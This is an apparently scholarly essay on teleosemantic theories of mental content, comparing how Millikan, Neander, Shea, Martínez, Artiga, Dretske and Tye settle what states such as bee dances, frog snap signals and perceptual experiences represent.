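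Millikan has sometimes described the correspondence between representations and the world as the basic representing relation, with functions added only to explain error. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that this is the wrong way round. A mapping rule is an isomorphism, which in the simplest case is a one-to-one pairing between two sets. In Shea's example of a music class where each parent brings one child, we can pair every child with its own parent, but any other one-to-one pairing of the children with the adults is also an isomorphism. We might also require some operation on bee dances to match an operation on nectar locations, but unless we specify which operations we mean, we can always find some that match.

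Shea illustrates the point with two invented codes for distance:

| Number of waggles | Regular code | Irregular code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Both codes are isomorphisms. In the regular code, the distance is 300 meters divided by the number of waggles, while the irregular code follows no formula. If bees had always flown 60 meters after seeing three waggles, and had found nectar there often enough, three waggles would represent nectar at 60 meters. So the code depends on what the watching bees did and where the nectar was when they succeeded. The mere existence of a mapping explains nothing, because both mappings exist whatever the bees do.

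This seems right, but it is not much of a problem for Millikan's theory, since her account of Normal explanations already selects one mapping from the many. The regular code does have an advantage. If a single mechanism produces dances by that formula, a dance of six waggles represents nectar at 50 meters even if no bee has danced it before, whereas the irregular code assigns nothing to six waggles.

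According to Ryder and colleagues, Millikan accepted most of this. She said she had always meant a correspondence between natural relations, such as the rotation of a dance and the rotation of a direction. But she thinks even an arbitrary code can yield new messages by substitution, as when one name replaces another in a sentence.

Millikan and Shea also disagree about whether bees use the structure of the code. Shea thinks they need only the correlation between each dance and a location. He contrasts the bees with someone who traces two routes on a map of Oxford and takes the shorter one, which works only because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. Millikan replies that correlation can't explain the bees' success, because a dance that was correct by accident would lead them to nectar just as well.

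### Concepts that nobody acts on

Bee dances and beaver tail splashes prompt specific behavior, but many human concepts never do. Someone might read about monotremes, the egg-laying mammals, and never do anything about them. If content depends on a consumer, something must use this person's concept of a monotreme, and it is not obvious what.

Shea's *Millikan's Consistency Testers and the Cultural Evolution of Concepts* examines Millikan's answer. Millikan suggests that people have an automatic mechanism that checks their judgments against each other. If I identify a bird as a sparrow by its song but as something else by its looks, the mechanism registers a conflict, and I become less inclined to apply the concept in one of those ways. If the conflicts continue, I may stop using the concept. This consistency tester is the consumer. It has a Normal explanation too, since judgments about monotremes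 will agree reliably only if the different ways of applying the concept all pick out the same kind of animal. Millikan argues that testing concepts this way is safer and faster than testing them in action, and that it makes faults easier to trace, because most actions depend on many beliefs at once.

Some evidence supports part of this proposal. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that when people are asked the same question several times, they are more confident in the answers they give consistently, and that their confidence tracks consistency better than it tracks accuracy. But Shea knew of no direct test of whether contradictions make people stop using a concept.

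Even if consistency testers exist, they may not determine content. Manolo Martínez objects that judgments would agree equally well if they concerned only states of affairs with which the thinker has some causal contact. This leaves it unclear why the concept should apply to all monotremes, including those that had no effect on anything the thinker saw or read. Shea notes that Millikan's general theory does not require consistency testers, because a concept could also get its content from a direct role in guiding behavior. But she would then need another account of concepts that have no such role.

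### Why Normal does not mean typical

Normal conditions need to hold only often enough for selection to maintain the mechanism. Artiga points out that the presence of an ovum is a Normal condition for a sperm's function, even though most sperm never meet one, because an ovum was present on every occasion when a sperm performed that function.

Millikan gives another argument against identifying "normal" with "average". Average conditions in the universe are those of nearly empty space, close to absolute zero. Counting only the conditions that mice are in doesn't solve the problem, because we could change their average by throwing every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. We would then have to describe Amos's dispositions by what he would do in outer space, where he would presumably explode.

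She also rejects the conditions that would be best for his survival. These would include a world without cats and a drug in his water to stop his cells from aging. Her own answer is the conditions in which mice found themselves when their dispositions actually helped them survive, and those conditions included cats. (Tye's optimal conditions are not open to quite the same objection, since they concern how well an animal's detecting states work and not how long the animal lives.)

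Because Normal conditions can be rare, a state can represent danger even if it is usually a false alarm. For the alarm state R, which a rustle in the leaves sets off, the argument goes as follows:

1. The mechanism that makes the animal run when R occurs exists because running in response to R helped the animal's ancestors.
2. Running helped them when, and because, a predator was near.
3. A state represents the condition that explains how its consumer succeeded on the occasions that account for the consumer's existence.
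4. So R represents a predator, even if most occurrences of R are false alarms.

Premise 1 is a historical claim that could be false. With 98 false alarms for every 19 true ones, running was beneficial overall only if the benefit of running at a true alarm outweighed the harm of a little more than five needless runs. That is plausible if the alternative was being eaten. If the response spread by luck, or as a side effect of something else, then on Millikan's theory R would not have this content. The theory also implies that R represented nothing in the first animal to have it. This is odd, but I doubt anyone has firm intuitions about that case.

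We can test premise 2 by imagining that the successful occasions had been slightly different. Running would still have helped if R had occurred with a predator nearby but no rustle, but not if there had been a rustle and no predator. So the predator explains the success, although the rustle correlates better with R. But oxygen also passes this test, since the animal wouldn't have escaped without it.

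Premise 3 is the most controversial. Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, in an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The kimu were color-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state B, which occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spread only for that reason. Millikan's theory then implies that B represents the absence of snorf and that no kimu represents red. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if we planted a red flag among them.

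Millikan accepts that B represents the absence of snorf. She argues that a state need not represent its cause. If it had to, a tortoise could never represent something as food, because nutritiousness is invisible. In her later reply, which Ryder and colleagues summarize, she adds that the example seems wrong partly because we attribute to the whole animal a content that belongs only to a state inside it. This makes the result easier to accept, but it also means that premise 3 covers only what some of a kimu's internal states represent, and most people would have hoped for a theory of what the kimu itself sees or wants.

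### Oxygen and poisoned peaches

Beavers couldn't reach cover without oxygen, so Millikan's account must explain why the tail slap doesn't represent danger together with enough oxygen to escape it. Using only the least detailed Normal explanation may not help, since even the least detailed explanation of how the heart works includes oxygen.

Ryder and colleagues answer that the slap maps onto danger and not onto oxygen, because its time and place vary with those of danger. But if Shea is right about mappings, another mapping pairs each slap with the oxygen at that place and time. The real difference is that oxygen is there whether or not a beaver slaps. Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Shea and to Bergman, uses this difference to restrict the content of R to conditions specific to R, meaning conditions that the consumer doesn't need and that don't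 Normally hold when R is absent. This reply seems better to me, and it works equally well for gravity.

Conditions that vary from one occasion to the next are a problem for Millikan's account. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, imagines a creature called Democritus with a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby and makes him grab and eat it. Most orange, round things around him are peaches, and peaches have helped creatures like him survive. But a peach helped only if it was nutritious and free of poison and no predator was waiting beside it. If the state represents everything that had to be true for eating to help, it represents a nutritious, unpoisoned peach with no predators nearby. In the limit, it represents whatever is good for Democritus. Karen Neander made the same objection about the frog, whose signal for prey would represent food that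 is not infected and has no crow standing next to it.

Millikan replies that a state can have such a specific content only if its producer has the function of making states that map onto that condition. The producer could have this function only if something near the senses carried information about the condition and the producer responded to it. She would say that light from a peach carries no information about poison, so "unpoisoned" is not part of the content.

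This reply may exclude too little. Suppose that 90% of the orange, round things near Democritus are peaches and that 95% of those peaches are free of poison. Then 85.5% of the orange, round things are unpoisoned peaches. If seeing something orange and round carries information about peaches, it is hard to see why it doesn't also carry information about unpoisoned peaches. One could set a threshold between 85.5% and 90%, but nothing in the theory suggests one.

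Appealing again to the least detailed explanation doesn't answer the objection. The absence of poison seems to be a further detail, which we could leave out by saying that Democritus got fed because he ate a peach. But "he ate something nutritious" is even less detailed, so the same appeal would replace "peach" with "food". We could then replace "food" with "something good for him", as the objection suggested.

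Measuring how much the mechanism helped doesn't settle what it detects either. Martínez shows that, in a simple model, its average contribution to fitness is the same whether we describe it as detecting peaches or as detecting orange, round things, because Democritus eats the same things under both descriptions. If he eats an orange ball, we count a false alarm under the first description and a correct detection under the second, but the ball does him the same amount of good or harm.

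Martínez thinks that Millikan's answer therefore leaves content indeterminate. He constructs the content from the many candidates instead of choosing one. The properties that mattered in the past, such as being nutritious and being orange and round, tend to occur together for some underlying reason, and the state represents the kind of thing in which they occur together. For Democritus this is presumably the peach. The proposal depends heavily on a theory of what makes something a kind. Millikan has such a theory, on which most of the kinds we recognize exist in the world and are not divisions we impose on it.

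### Natural information

Millikan's reply about poison depends on what information reaches the producer. The definition of content we started with referred only to what the consumer needed, so has she changed her theory?

Millikan's notion of natural information is weaker than Dretske's, which requires certainty. In *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), she allows something to carry natural information within a limited area. Tracks in one wood may be signs of quail because quail make them there, even though pheasants make identical tracks in the next wood. In *Beyond Concepts* (2017), she argues that representations always carry natural information about what they represent if their producers made them in the Normal way.

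However, Millikan denies that representations have the function of carrying information. Suppose misleading evidence leads someone to believe that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and by luck he is. Ryder and colleagues explain that, on Millikan's view, this belief carries no natural information about where Dennett is, because it arose in the wrong way. But anyone who acts on it will find him. The consumer needs a true belief and does equally well however the belief arose, so Millikan concludes that selection favored producers for making true representations, not for making them in a particular way.

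In the abstract of "Consumers Need Information" (2007, on PhilArchive), Shea notes that scientists explain a simple organism's successful behavior by saying that a true representation caused it. He argues that teleosemantics can't justify such explanations. If a true representation is just one that occurs when acting on it would succeed, its truth seems to explain very little about why the act succeeded. He therefore requires that simple representations also carry correlational information about what they represent. Millikan replied that we can explain success by truth without mentioning information. I think she is right, at least about the bees. Past successes determine that a certain dance represents nectar 100 meters away, but the presence of nectar there today is a separate fact, and it explains why today's bees come back with food.

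For signals like the slap and the dance, then, Millikan's later emphasis on information need not change the theory. Information explains how producers are right often enough, while the consumer's past success still determines what counts as being right. The theory does change when she uses information to limit content, as in her reply about poison.

The change is larger in her recent work on concepts. In *Unicepts*, Millikan (2025) uses "unicept" for one person's way of linking together everything they have learned about a thing. She says a unicept refers to whatever it has been collecting information about. In Millikan's *Reply to Nick Shea*, Bing meets Tweedledee and Bang meets Tweedledum, and Bing and Bang notice and remember exactly the same things. Bing's unicept is still of Tweedledee and Bang's is of Tweedledum, because that is where their information came from.

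Neither statement mentions a consumer. Shea observes that in her writings after 1984, Millikan often seems to have the input in mind when she discusses concepts, and he suspects that a full account needs both the input and the consumer. But the two can conflict. Suppose that Bing learned everything he knows by watching Tweedledee through a window. Whenever Bing wants help, he leaves a note for the man he has watched, and Tweedledum always finds it and helps. By the 2025 account, Bing's unicept refers to Tweedledee. By the 1984 theory, it seems to refer to Tweedledum, because his presence explains why acting on it has worked.

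## What the frog's signal represents: two ways of using function

The conflict in Bing's case, between where a state's information comes from and what its consumer needs, also arises for much simpler animals. Philosophers have argued about it mostly by discussing the frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things and often gets a fly. A state in the frog's brain triggers the snap. Millikan and Neander both use selected functions to work out what that state represents, but they get different answers. Millikan starts from what the snapping mechanism needed to feed frogs, while Neander starts from what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to.

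### Ewert's toads

In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described frogs as having bug detectors. Withrington recounts in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that they also found any small moving object could fool a frog, including a bit of dangled meat.

The neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert began more detailed experiments, on common toads, in the early 1960s. He moved black shapes around a toad against a white background and counted how often it turned toward them. In *Correlation Analysis of Prey Feature Detectors in Toads*, Ewert (1978) started with a small square and lengthened it in steps, up to ten times, either along the direction of movement or across it. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* reports that, within limits, toads treated a stripe as prey if its long side lay along its path, but not if it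 lay across it. The laboratory called these stripes "worms" and "antiworms" respectively. A horizontal stripe is a worm when it moves sideways and an antiworm when it moves up or down, so toads respond to a relation between shape and movement. They do this as soon as they leave the tadpole stage, before they have caught anything.

Ewert also recorded from single T5.2 cells in the toad's optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain. When a worm stripe entered the part of the scene a cell responded to, the cell's firing rose sharply, and just after the peak the toad turned toward the stripe. For an antiworm stripe of the same size, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. Electrical stimulation of the layer that contains these cells made toads behave as if prey were there. When Ewert destroyed a neighboring area that inhibits the cells, both the cells and the toads stopped distinguishing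 worms from antiworms.

Firing in these cells seems to be the kind of state philosophers have in mind, and we can call it the snap signal. Philosophers roughly describe what sets it off as "small, dark and moving".

### Three ways a function can leave content open

A fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the retina sends impulses along the optic nerve. Natural selection kept a visual system that responded to flies, but the system responded to them by responding to each of these causes nearer to the signal. We could therefore say its function was to respond to any of them. This is the distality problem, which Artiga and Sebastián raised for purely informational theories, and it remains when we add functions to such a theory.

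Even if the snap signal concerns the object in front of the frog, it is unclear which of the object's properties it represents. Fodor imagined that in a frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and vice versa. Snapping at flies then helped the frog's ancestors exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so their history gives us no reason to prefer one description of the function. But the choice affects what counts as an error. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the signal represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things.

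Indeterminacy can also arise without any such coincidence, because selection favors a trait for a chain of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Neander's example of antelopes with a new form of hemoglobin that lets them take up more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground, where they find richer pasture and become healthier. Selection favored the new form for all of these effects. It likewise favored the frog's detector for responding to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed it and helped it survive. The fly's look matters at the start of this chain and its nutrients matter later. That would be true even if most small, dark, moving things weren't food.

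In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls the distality problem "horizontal" indeterminacy. He uses "vertical" for any indeterminacy about which property of an object a state represents, whether it comes from a coincidence or from a chain of benefits. A theory can solve one of these problems and do badly on the other.

### Bacteria that follow a magnet

Dretske encountered the distality problem when he added functions to his account of information in 1986. On his new theory, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Indicating is what he had earlier called carrying information, except that he replaced the receiver's knowledge with suitable background conditions, because knowledge already has content. He hoped to explain misrepresentation as a state's failure to perform its function.

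He tested the idea on ocean bacteria that do best without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen. But we could also say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and they did that correctly, since the bar magnet changed the field. Selection for indicating the sediment was also selection for indicating the field, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

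A second sense wouldn't help much to settle what the bacteria's state represents. If they could also find the sediment by its darkness, the state might represent "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske therefore required that an animal be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, defends this answer with the example of a kangaroo rat that can recognize a rattlesnake by sight or sound and can learn to recognize one by smell. The rat may add to any list of cues we write down, so no fixed list can be what its snake state always represents, but the snake stays the same as the list grows.

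The list is finite at any given moment, so one could object that the state may represent today's list today and a longer list tomorrow. Garson answers that content follows function, and no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to today's list. The rat has a mechanism for responding to whatever cues it learns to use. This answers the objection, but it suggests another candidate for what the state represents, "a cue that this rat has learned to use", which is nearer than the snake and doesn't change as the list grows. Garson could reply that the cues were useful only because they went with snakes. But magnetic north was useful to the bacteria only because it went with sediment, and Dretske didn't think that this settled what their state represented.

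Requiring learning also seems to exclude too much. Toads distinguish worms from antiworms without practice, and it would be surprising if innate perception could never be wrong. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that requiring learning doesn't guarantee that error is possible anyway. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, though he still thought it necessary for the kind of content that explains behavior. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, finds a persistent problem in theories that base content on an animal's past: whatever makes content determinate tends to make error impossible. He proposes to look forward instead, to the animal's ability to detect its own errors.

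### Millikan's use and Neander's means

Millikan's solution to the distality problem doesn't require learning. Artiga explains that on this approach we hold the signal fixed and ask what else the consumer needed. Light on the retina contributed to the frog's meals only by helping to produce the snap signal. Given that the frog is going to snap, removing the light makes no difference to whether it gets fed, but removing the fly does. By the same reasoning, the bacteria needed oxygen-free water in the direction they swam, so their state is false when the bar magnet misdirects them.

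As the poisoned peaches example showed, theories that start from what is useful can make content too specific. Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, calls this the Output Problem. For example, a male's mate detector might represent a fertile mate that will not die before reproducing. Theories that start from what an animal can detect tend instead to assign contents that are too close to the senses, which is the Input Problem.

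Neander starts from what an animal can detect and tries to avoid the Input Problem. In her theory, a system responds to a thing when that thing causes some change in the system. For a state R of a perceptual system, a cause C and a nearer cause Q, her definition is roughly as follows:

> R represents C, and not Q, if
>
> 1. selection favored the system for producing R in response to C, and
> 2. if selection also favored it for producing R in response to Q, it did so because responding to Q was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

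The first clause can't exclude light on the retina, because any system that selection favored for responding to flies by sight must also respond to the light they reflect. The second clause is meant to exclude it, because the frog's visual system responded to patterns of light in order to respond to objects, not the other way around. So the snap signal represents something about the object.

Carolyn Price and Artiga have questioned whether the second clause fits with Neander's basic idea that content depends on causal responses. If we may follow a chain from means to ends, why stop at the object's shape and movement, when responding to those was a means of getting food? Neander answers that we have to stop at the properties that cause the response. A fly's nutrients don't make the frog's cells fire, so selection can't have favored the frog's visual system for responding to them.

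Peter Schulte invented a case in which the causal chain goes back further. Suppose a certain insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red, because toads need potassium. The potassium causes the redness, which causes the signal, so the toad's visual system responds to potassium by responding to redness. Neander's definition therefore implies that the signal represents potassium. She wanted her definition to imply that perception represents surface properties and not hidden ones, so she would have to change it or accept this result.

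According to Garson, Schulte proposes that a perceptual state represents something distal only if a constancy mechanism produces it. Such a mechanism lets an animal keep track of a stable feature of an object while the stimulation of its senses varies. Ewert found one in toads. A square 1 cm across takes up about 6 degrees of the view from 10 cm away and about 3 degrees from 20 cm. Cells in the toad's retina responded to this angle, but in freely moving toads the cells in the tectum responded to the square's real size. So no single pattern on the retina is the normal cause of the signal. A long list of patterns does count as a normal cause, but Schulte excludes it by requiring the most natural, or least disjunctive, cause. If several causes are equally natural, he picks the nearest, so the signal in the potassium case represents redness.

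Garson objects that the part about constancy repeats Dretske's argument. Dretske wanted many different stimuli to lead to one state, and he allowed them to come from several senses, whereas Schulte limits his mechanisms to one sense without giving a reason. Garson also calls the ban on disjunctive causes ad hoc, which may be too harsh. Artiga, following Kim Sterelny, points out that philosophers in general need some way to prefer "fly" to "fly or flying pig", and that it would be unfair to expect theories of content to solve this problem alone. But unlike flying pigs, the patterns on Schulte's list have actually caused the signal, so he still needs a reason for ignoring them.

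### Food, flies and moving shapes

Even if we agree that the signal is about an object, vertical indeterminacy remains. On Millikan's theory, the signal represents frog food. The snapping mechanism exists because it fed frogs, which it could do only when there was food where it snapped. It didn't matter whether the food was a fly, and being small and dark didn't make a thing nourishing. Withrington notes that Millikan wrote of "an edible bug" in 1990 and switched to frog food a year later, which her principle seems to imply.

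On Neander's theory, the signal represents something small, dark and moving or, for toads, something small and elongated that moves in the direction of its longest side. These features cause the signal, and selection favored the system for responding to them because things with them were nutritious often enough. This avoids Millikan's difficulty with infected flies, since a frog's eyes don't respond to infection.

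A healthy frog that snaps at cardboard then makes no mistake, though it gets no food. The signal misrepresents if something large and looming sets it off. This can happen in frogs with a damaged thalamus, which try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Healthy toads may make errors too. When Ewert moved a white, worm-shaped stripe against a black background, toads aimed at its trailing end instead of its leading end and usually snapped behind it. If selection favored the signal for showing where the front of a moving object is, the signal was wrong about the stripe.

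Martínez and Artiga both think that the frog's signal represents a fly. On Martínez's theory, a signal represents the kind in which the useful and detectable properties occur together. Artiga argues that this theory can't rule out light on the retina as the content, because it gives the consumer no role, and that it has trouble with properties such as redness that don't form a kind. He therefore starts with all the properties needed to explain the consumer's success, and takes the content to be the one that best explains why the others occur together.

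His main example is a dragonfly that catches a mosquito. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, winged and nutritious, but being nutritious doesn't explain why it has wings. So the dragonfly's state represents a mosquito. Similarly, honeybees that collect water to cool their hive represent water, because being H₂O explains why the substance is liquid and why it cools the hive when it evaporates.

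But real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers, and being a mosquito doesn't explain why those are nutritious. Artiga accepts that the state then represents "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on, and says that "bug" would be approximately right. A toad eats beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes, among other things, so its signal would presumably represent an even longer list. This is a little disappointing, because the theory is meant to make content determinate.

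The candidates differ on when the signal is accurate:

| What the signal represents | A fly | A bit of dangled meat | A moving piece of cardboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food (Millikan) | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| A fly (Martínez, Artiga) | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

Nicholas Agar combines the first two and says the signal represents small, dark, moving frog food. Artiga thinks that if we allow this, we will end up adding "nutritious", "unpoisoned" and every other property that mattered, and that no scientist attributes contents like that.

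Bergman, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, accepts that the frog's signal has no single correct content, and compares this with vagueness. Some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't, but there is no exact height at which people start to be tall. Similarly, on every reading the signal is accurate if there is a fly and inaccurate if an injured frog is attacking its own leg, but there may be no fact about whether it is accurate when the frog snaps at cardboard. Bergman thinks this kind of indeterminacy would explain why philosophers still disagree about the frog, and that it probably doesn't extend to human beliefs. Artiga worries that it would extend to many human brain states below the level of belief, which cognitive scientists usually treat as having determinate contents.

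We can only infer what the other two accounts would imply about toads. A statistical account would probably favor the moving shape over food, because food that lies still seldom sets off the signal and moving cardboard often does. This agrees with Neander's answer, but only if we have some other way to exclude the pattern on the retina. The result also depends on which toads we count. For a toad that had spent its life in Ewert's laboratory, the most-frequent version might imply that the signal represents cardboard.

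An optimal-conditions account like Tye's would presumably also imply that the signal represents the moving shape. In perfect light and at close range, a cardboard worm still sets off the signal, so the signal doesn't occur only when there is food. The toad would also have to be attentive, since Ewert found that the cells respond only weakly to worm stripes in a toad that isn't ready to hunt. Someone who thinks the signal represents food could say that conditions aren't optimal when there is cardboard around, but they would need a reason that doesn't already assume that the signal represents food.

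### The kimu again

Pietroski's kimu are a more extreme case than the frog. Their brain state B occurs in response to red, and it spread because climbing toward red kept them away from the snorf. A fly is both what the frog sees and what feeds it, whereas the red sunrise did the kimu no good in itself. Millikan accepts that B represents the absence of snorf and denies that a state has to represent its cause. On Neander's theory, B represents red, because selection favored the kimu's visual system for responding to red. The example therefore seems to be a problem only for teleological theories that rely on the consumer, though Pietroski suggested that it might be a problem for all of them.

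Price, whose theory is close to Millikan's, defends Millikan's answer by arguing that it explains the kimu's behavior better. She thinks the point of attributing contents is to show why a creature's behavior is reasonable, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that a desire to see red is reason enough, and that scientists may not be trying to show that behavior is reasonable.

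Pietroski's example of a red flag among a crowd of snorf is also awkward for Price. She could say that the kimu approaches because it wrongly takes the place to be free of snorf, which would make its approach reasonable. But to explain why it makes this mistake here and not at another spot full of snorf, we would have to mention that the flag is red.

Withrington describes a real case with a similar structure. Spix's disc-winged bats roost in tubular leaves, and a bat inside a leaf calls to guide other members of its group there. Roosts protect bats from predators, so if the calls evolved for this reason, Millikan's theory seems to imply that they represent a place safe from predators. But the biologists who study the bats say the calls convey the location of a roost. This seems less serious than the kimu case, because a roost is normally safe and it is hard to think of a call that would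 be accurate on one reading and inaccurate on the other.

### What psychologists need content to explain

Without an independent test, these disputes come down to which answer sounds right. Neander proposed looking at what scientists need contents for. Mainstream theories of vision are meant to explain how stimulation of an animal's eyes leads to its response, and they hold that vision represents the surface features of objects before anything deeper, such as whether they are nutritious. On Millikan's theory, the frog would represent the deeper property and not the surface features. In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte similarly proposes judging theories of content by whether they fit our best scientific explanations of animal behavior. He concludes that Millikan's theory fails for the frog because the content it assigns includes being food but omits being small, dark and moving.

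Withrington accepts the test but thinks Neander and Schulte have misread the science. Ewert wrote of toads interpreting a dummy as a prey animal, and David Ingle, whose frog research Schulte relies on, described his subject as how frogs recognize food, meaning prey. More recent writers use similar language. *From perception to behavior*, a review of research on young zebrafish, describes the fish as tending to interpret spots 5 to 8 degrees across as prey and larger ones as predators.

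According to Withrington, people who study animal behavior distinguish what an animal recognizes from how it recognizes it and why the ability evolved. A toad recognizes prey by detecting small moving stimuli, and the ability evolved because prey is nutritious. If so, Neander has confused what the toad recognizes with how the toad recognizes it, and Millikan has confused what the toad recognizes with why the ability evolved.

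The difference also affects animal signals. Vervet monkeys have a call that researchers say designates leopards and similar predators, and other vervets run up trees when they hear it. Running up a tree helped only if the leopard was hunting, so a theory based on benefits seems to imply that the call represents a leopard that is hungry or has cubs to feed. Withrington therefore adds a condition from Neander, that a signal can represent only something that is among its normal causes. Vervets respond to a leopard whether or not it is hungry, so hunger is not part of the call's content.

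However, scientists' use of the word "prey" may not settle what the snap signal represents. Ewert calls the T5.2 cells prey detectors because their firing measures the probability that a stimulus fits his "figural prey category". He worked out this category from the toads' behavior and defines it by the proportions of a moving shape. A cardboard worm fits it as well as a real one, so by this definition a toad that turns toward cardboard makes no mistake, which is Neander's view. But Ewert also describes the category's members as potential prey animals, which is closer to Withrington's view.

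It is more useful to ask what we want to explain. To predict which new shapes a toad will turn toward, we need to know the shapes' proportions and how they move, and knowing that the signal represents food doesn't help. To explain why turning toward such shapes usually gets the toad a meal, we need to mention that most of them are edible animals. Artiga thinks that one content can explain both the successes and the mistakes, and that toads snap at cardboard because they falsely represent a fly. But toads don't snap at just any piece of cardboard, and to explain why they ignore an antiworm, we would have to mention how far it extends along its path and across it.

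## Tye: the conditions in which a system works at its best

Michael Tye developed his theory of content to explain what experiences are like for those who have them, which he thinks depends on what the experiences represent. People who argue about the snap signal, by contrast, seldom ask whether a toad feels anything when it sees a worm.

### What experiences are like

The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like to have it. Tasting chocolate, for example, has a different phenomenal character from stubbing a toe. Tracking representationalism is an attempt to explain phenomenal character in physical terms (Bourget and Mendelovici 2013). It holds that phenomenal character is a kind of content, and that a state gets its content by tracking something in the world, which means detecting it or correlating with it in the right way. Its best-known defenders are Tye, William Lycan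 and Dretske.

The most familiar argument for identifying phenomenal character with content starts from what we notice when we attend to our own experiences. In Harman's example, Eloise looks at a tree and notices the green of its leaves and the brown of its trunk. If she tries to attend to her experience instead of the tree, she still finds only greens and browns that seem to belong to the tree. She would notice the same qualities if she were hallucinating a tree. Tye concludes that these are qualities her experience represents something as having. The argument is controversial, and blurry vision is a common counterexample because the blur seems to belong to the seeing and not to the thing seen.

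Content alone can't make a state an experience, since a sleeping person still believes that tomatoes are red, and early stages of vision may represent red without anyone being aware of it. Tye therefore adds three conditions, which Macpherson (2003) sets out in a review of Tye's *Consciousness, Color and Content*. The content must be "poised", or ready to affect beliefs and desires directly. It must be nonconceptual, so that you can have the experience without the concepts needed to describe it. And it must be abstract, meaning that no particular object is part of it.

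Macpherson doubts that "poised" is precise enough. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they can often guess correctly what is there. Tye's explanation is that their visual states aren't poised, because they don't believe their guesses. Macpherson replies that a patient who learned about her condition might well start to believe them.

According to Closer To Truth's *Tye's Contingentism*, Tye has since come to think that a kind of proto-consciousness exists at the most fundamental level of reality. We can assess his theory of content separately, but in its original role it had to meet an unusually high standard, because if phenomenal character is content, a theory that gets the content of an experience wrong also gets wrong how the experience feels.

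### The formula

Tye and Brian Cutter stated the theory of content in their 2011 paper "Tracking Representationalism and the Painfulness of Pain". Gray (2019), in *On the Content and Character of Pain Experience*, quotes their formula, which amounts to this:

> An individual x's being in state S represents that p in virtue of the fact that, under optimal conditions, x is in S if and only if p and because p.

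"In virtue of" means that the covariation makes S represent p, and isn't just evidence that it does. As in the general schema, "only if" excludes foxes from the content, and "if" rules out a content that covers only some dogs.

"Because" excludes coincidences and helps to choose between properties that always go together. Adam Pautz gives an example in a comment on Martínez's blog post *Tye's new take on pain*. Suppose all red things happen to be radioactive, and we build a detector that beeps when something red is present. It also beeps if and only if something radioactive is present. But if we removed the radioactivity from a red thing, the detector would still beep, so it beeps because the thing is red.

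Tye's 2000 formula is explicitly counterfactual. A state S of a creature x represents that p if, were conditions optimal, x would be in S if and only if p, and because p. Conditions therefore need never actually be optimal. Someone who had spent her whole life in fog could still have a state that represents dogs, because of what would cause it in clear air. Cummins points out in *Mental Representation and Meaning* that on a definition of this kind, even a person whose perceptions all come from a deceiving demon could represent cats. Millikan's theory, by contrast, requires some actual successes in the past.

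Tye also uses "because" to exclude disjunctive contents. Gray reports Tye's argument that if either of two properties can produce S, each occurrence of S is due to one property or the other, never to their disjunction, which doesn't cause anything. But if foxes as well as dogs set off S in optimal conditions, S has no content under Tye's formula. It doesn't represent dogs, because it also occurs without them, and it doesn't represent "dog or fox", because the disjunction doesn't cause it. Tye therefore needs optimal conditions to be ones in which foxes don't set off S.

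The formula also has trouble with experiences that track one property in two ways. A square standing on its corner can look like a tilted square or like an upright diamond. Macpherson notes that these experiences differ in phenomenal character, so for Tye they must differ in content, although the shape is the same. She thinks nobody has satisfactorily shown how their content could differ.

### What "optimal" means

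Tye has explained the privileged conditions in several ways. Speaks (2009), in *Inverted earth*, describes the view in Tye's 1995 book *Ten Problems of Consciousness* as mixed. For evolved creatures, content depends on the causes that led natural selection to favor a state. For an accidental replica, which formed by chance and so has no evolutionary history, content might depend on what causes the state in normal conditions where the replica now lives.

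In his 2000 book, Tye tried to cover both cases with one account of optimal conditions. According to Speaks, an ordinary person and her accidental replica on Earth have the same optimal conditions on this account. Bartlett calls the account a mixture of a covariation theory and a historical one. Tye had considered relying on a person's present environment alone, but gave this up because of a problem about people who move to a world with inverted colors.

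Tye and Cutter define the optimal conditions for vision as the sort that natural selection, or some similar process during the individual's development, designed it to operate in. They intend the same definition for the other senses and for pain. The reference to development lets the definition cover states that a person acquires by learning.

However, a system may not work best in the conditions it evolved for. In the valley that is foggy for eleven months of the year, natural selection would have shaped people's eyes mostly in fog. If "optimal" means best, only the clear days count, and the walker's state represents a dog. If it means the conditions the system evolved for, fog counts too. Foxes then set off the state in optimal conditions, so it represents nothing.

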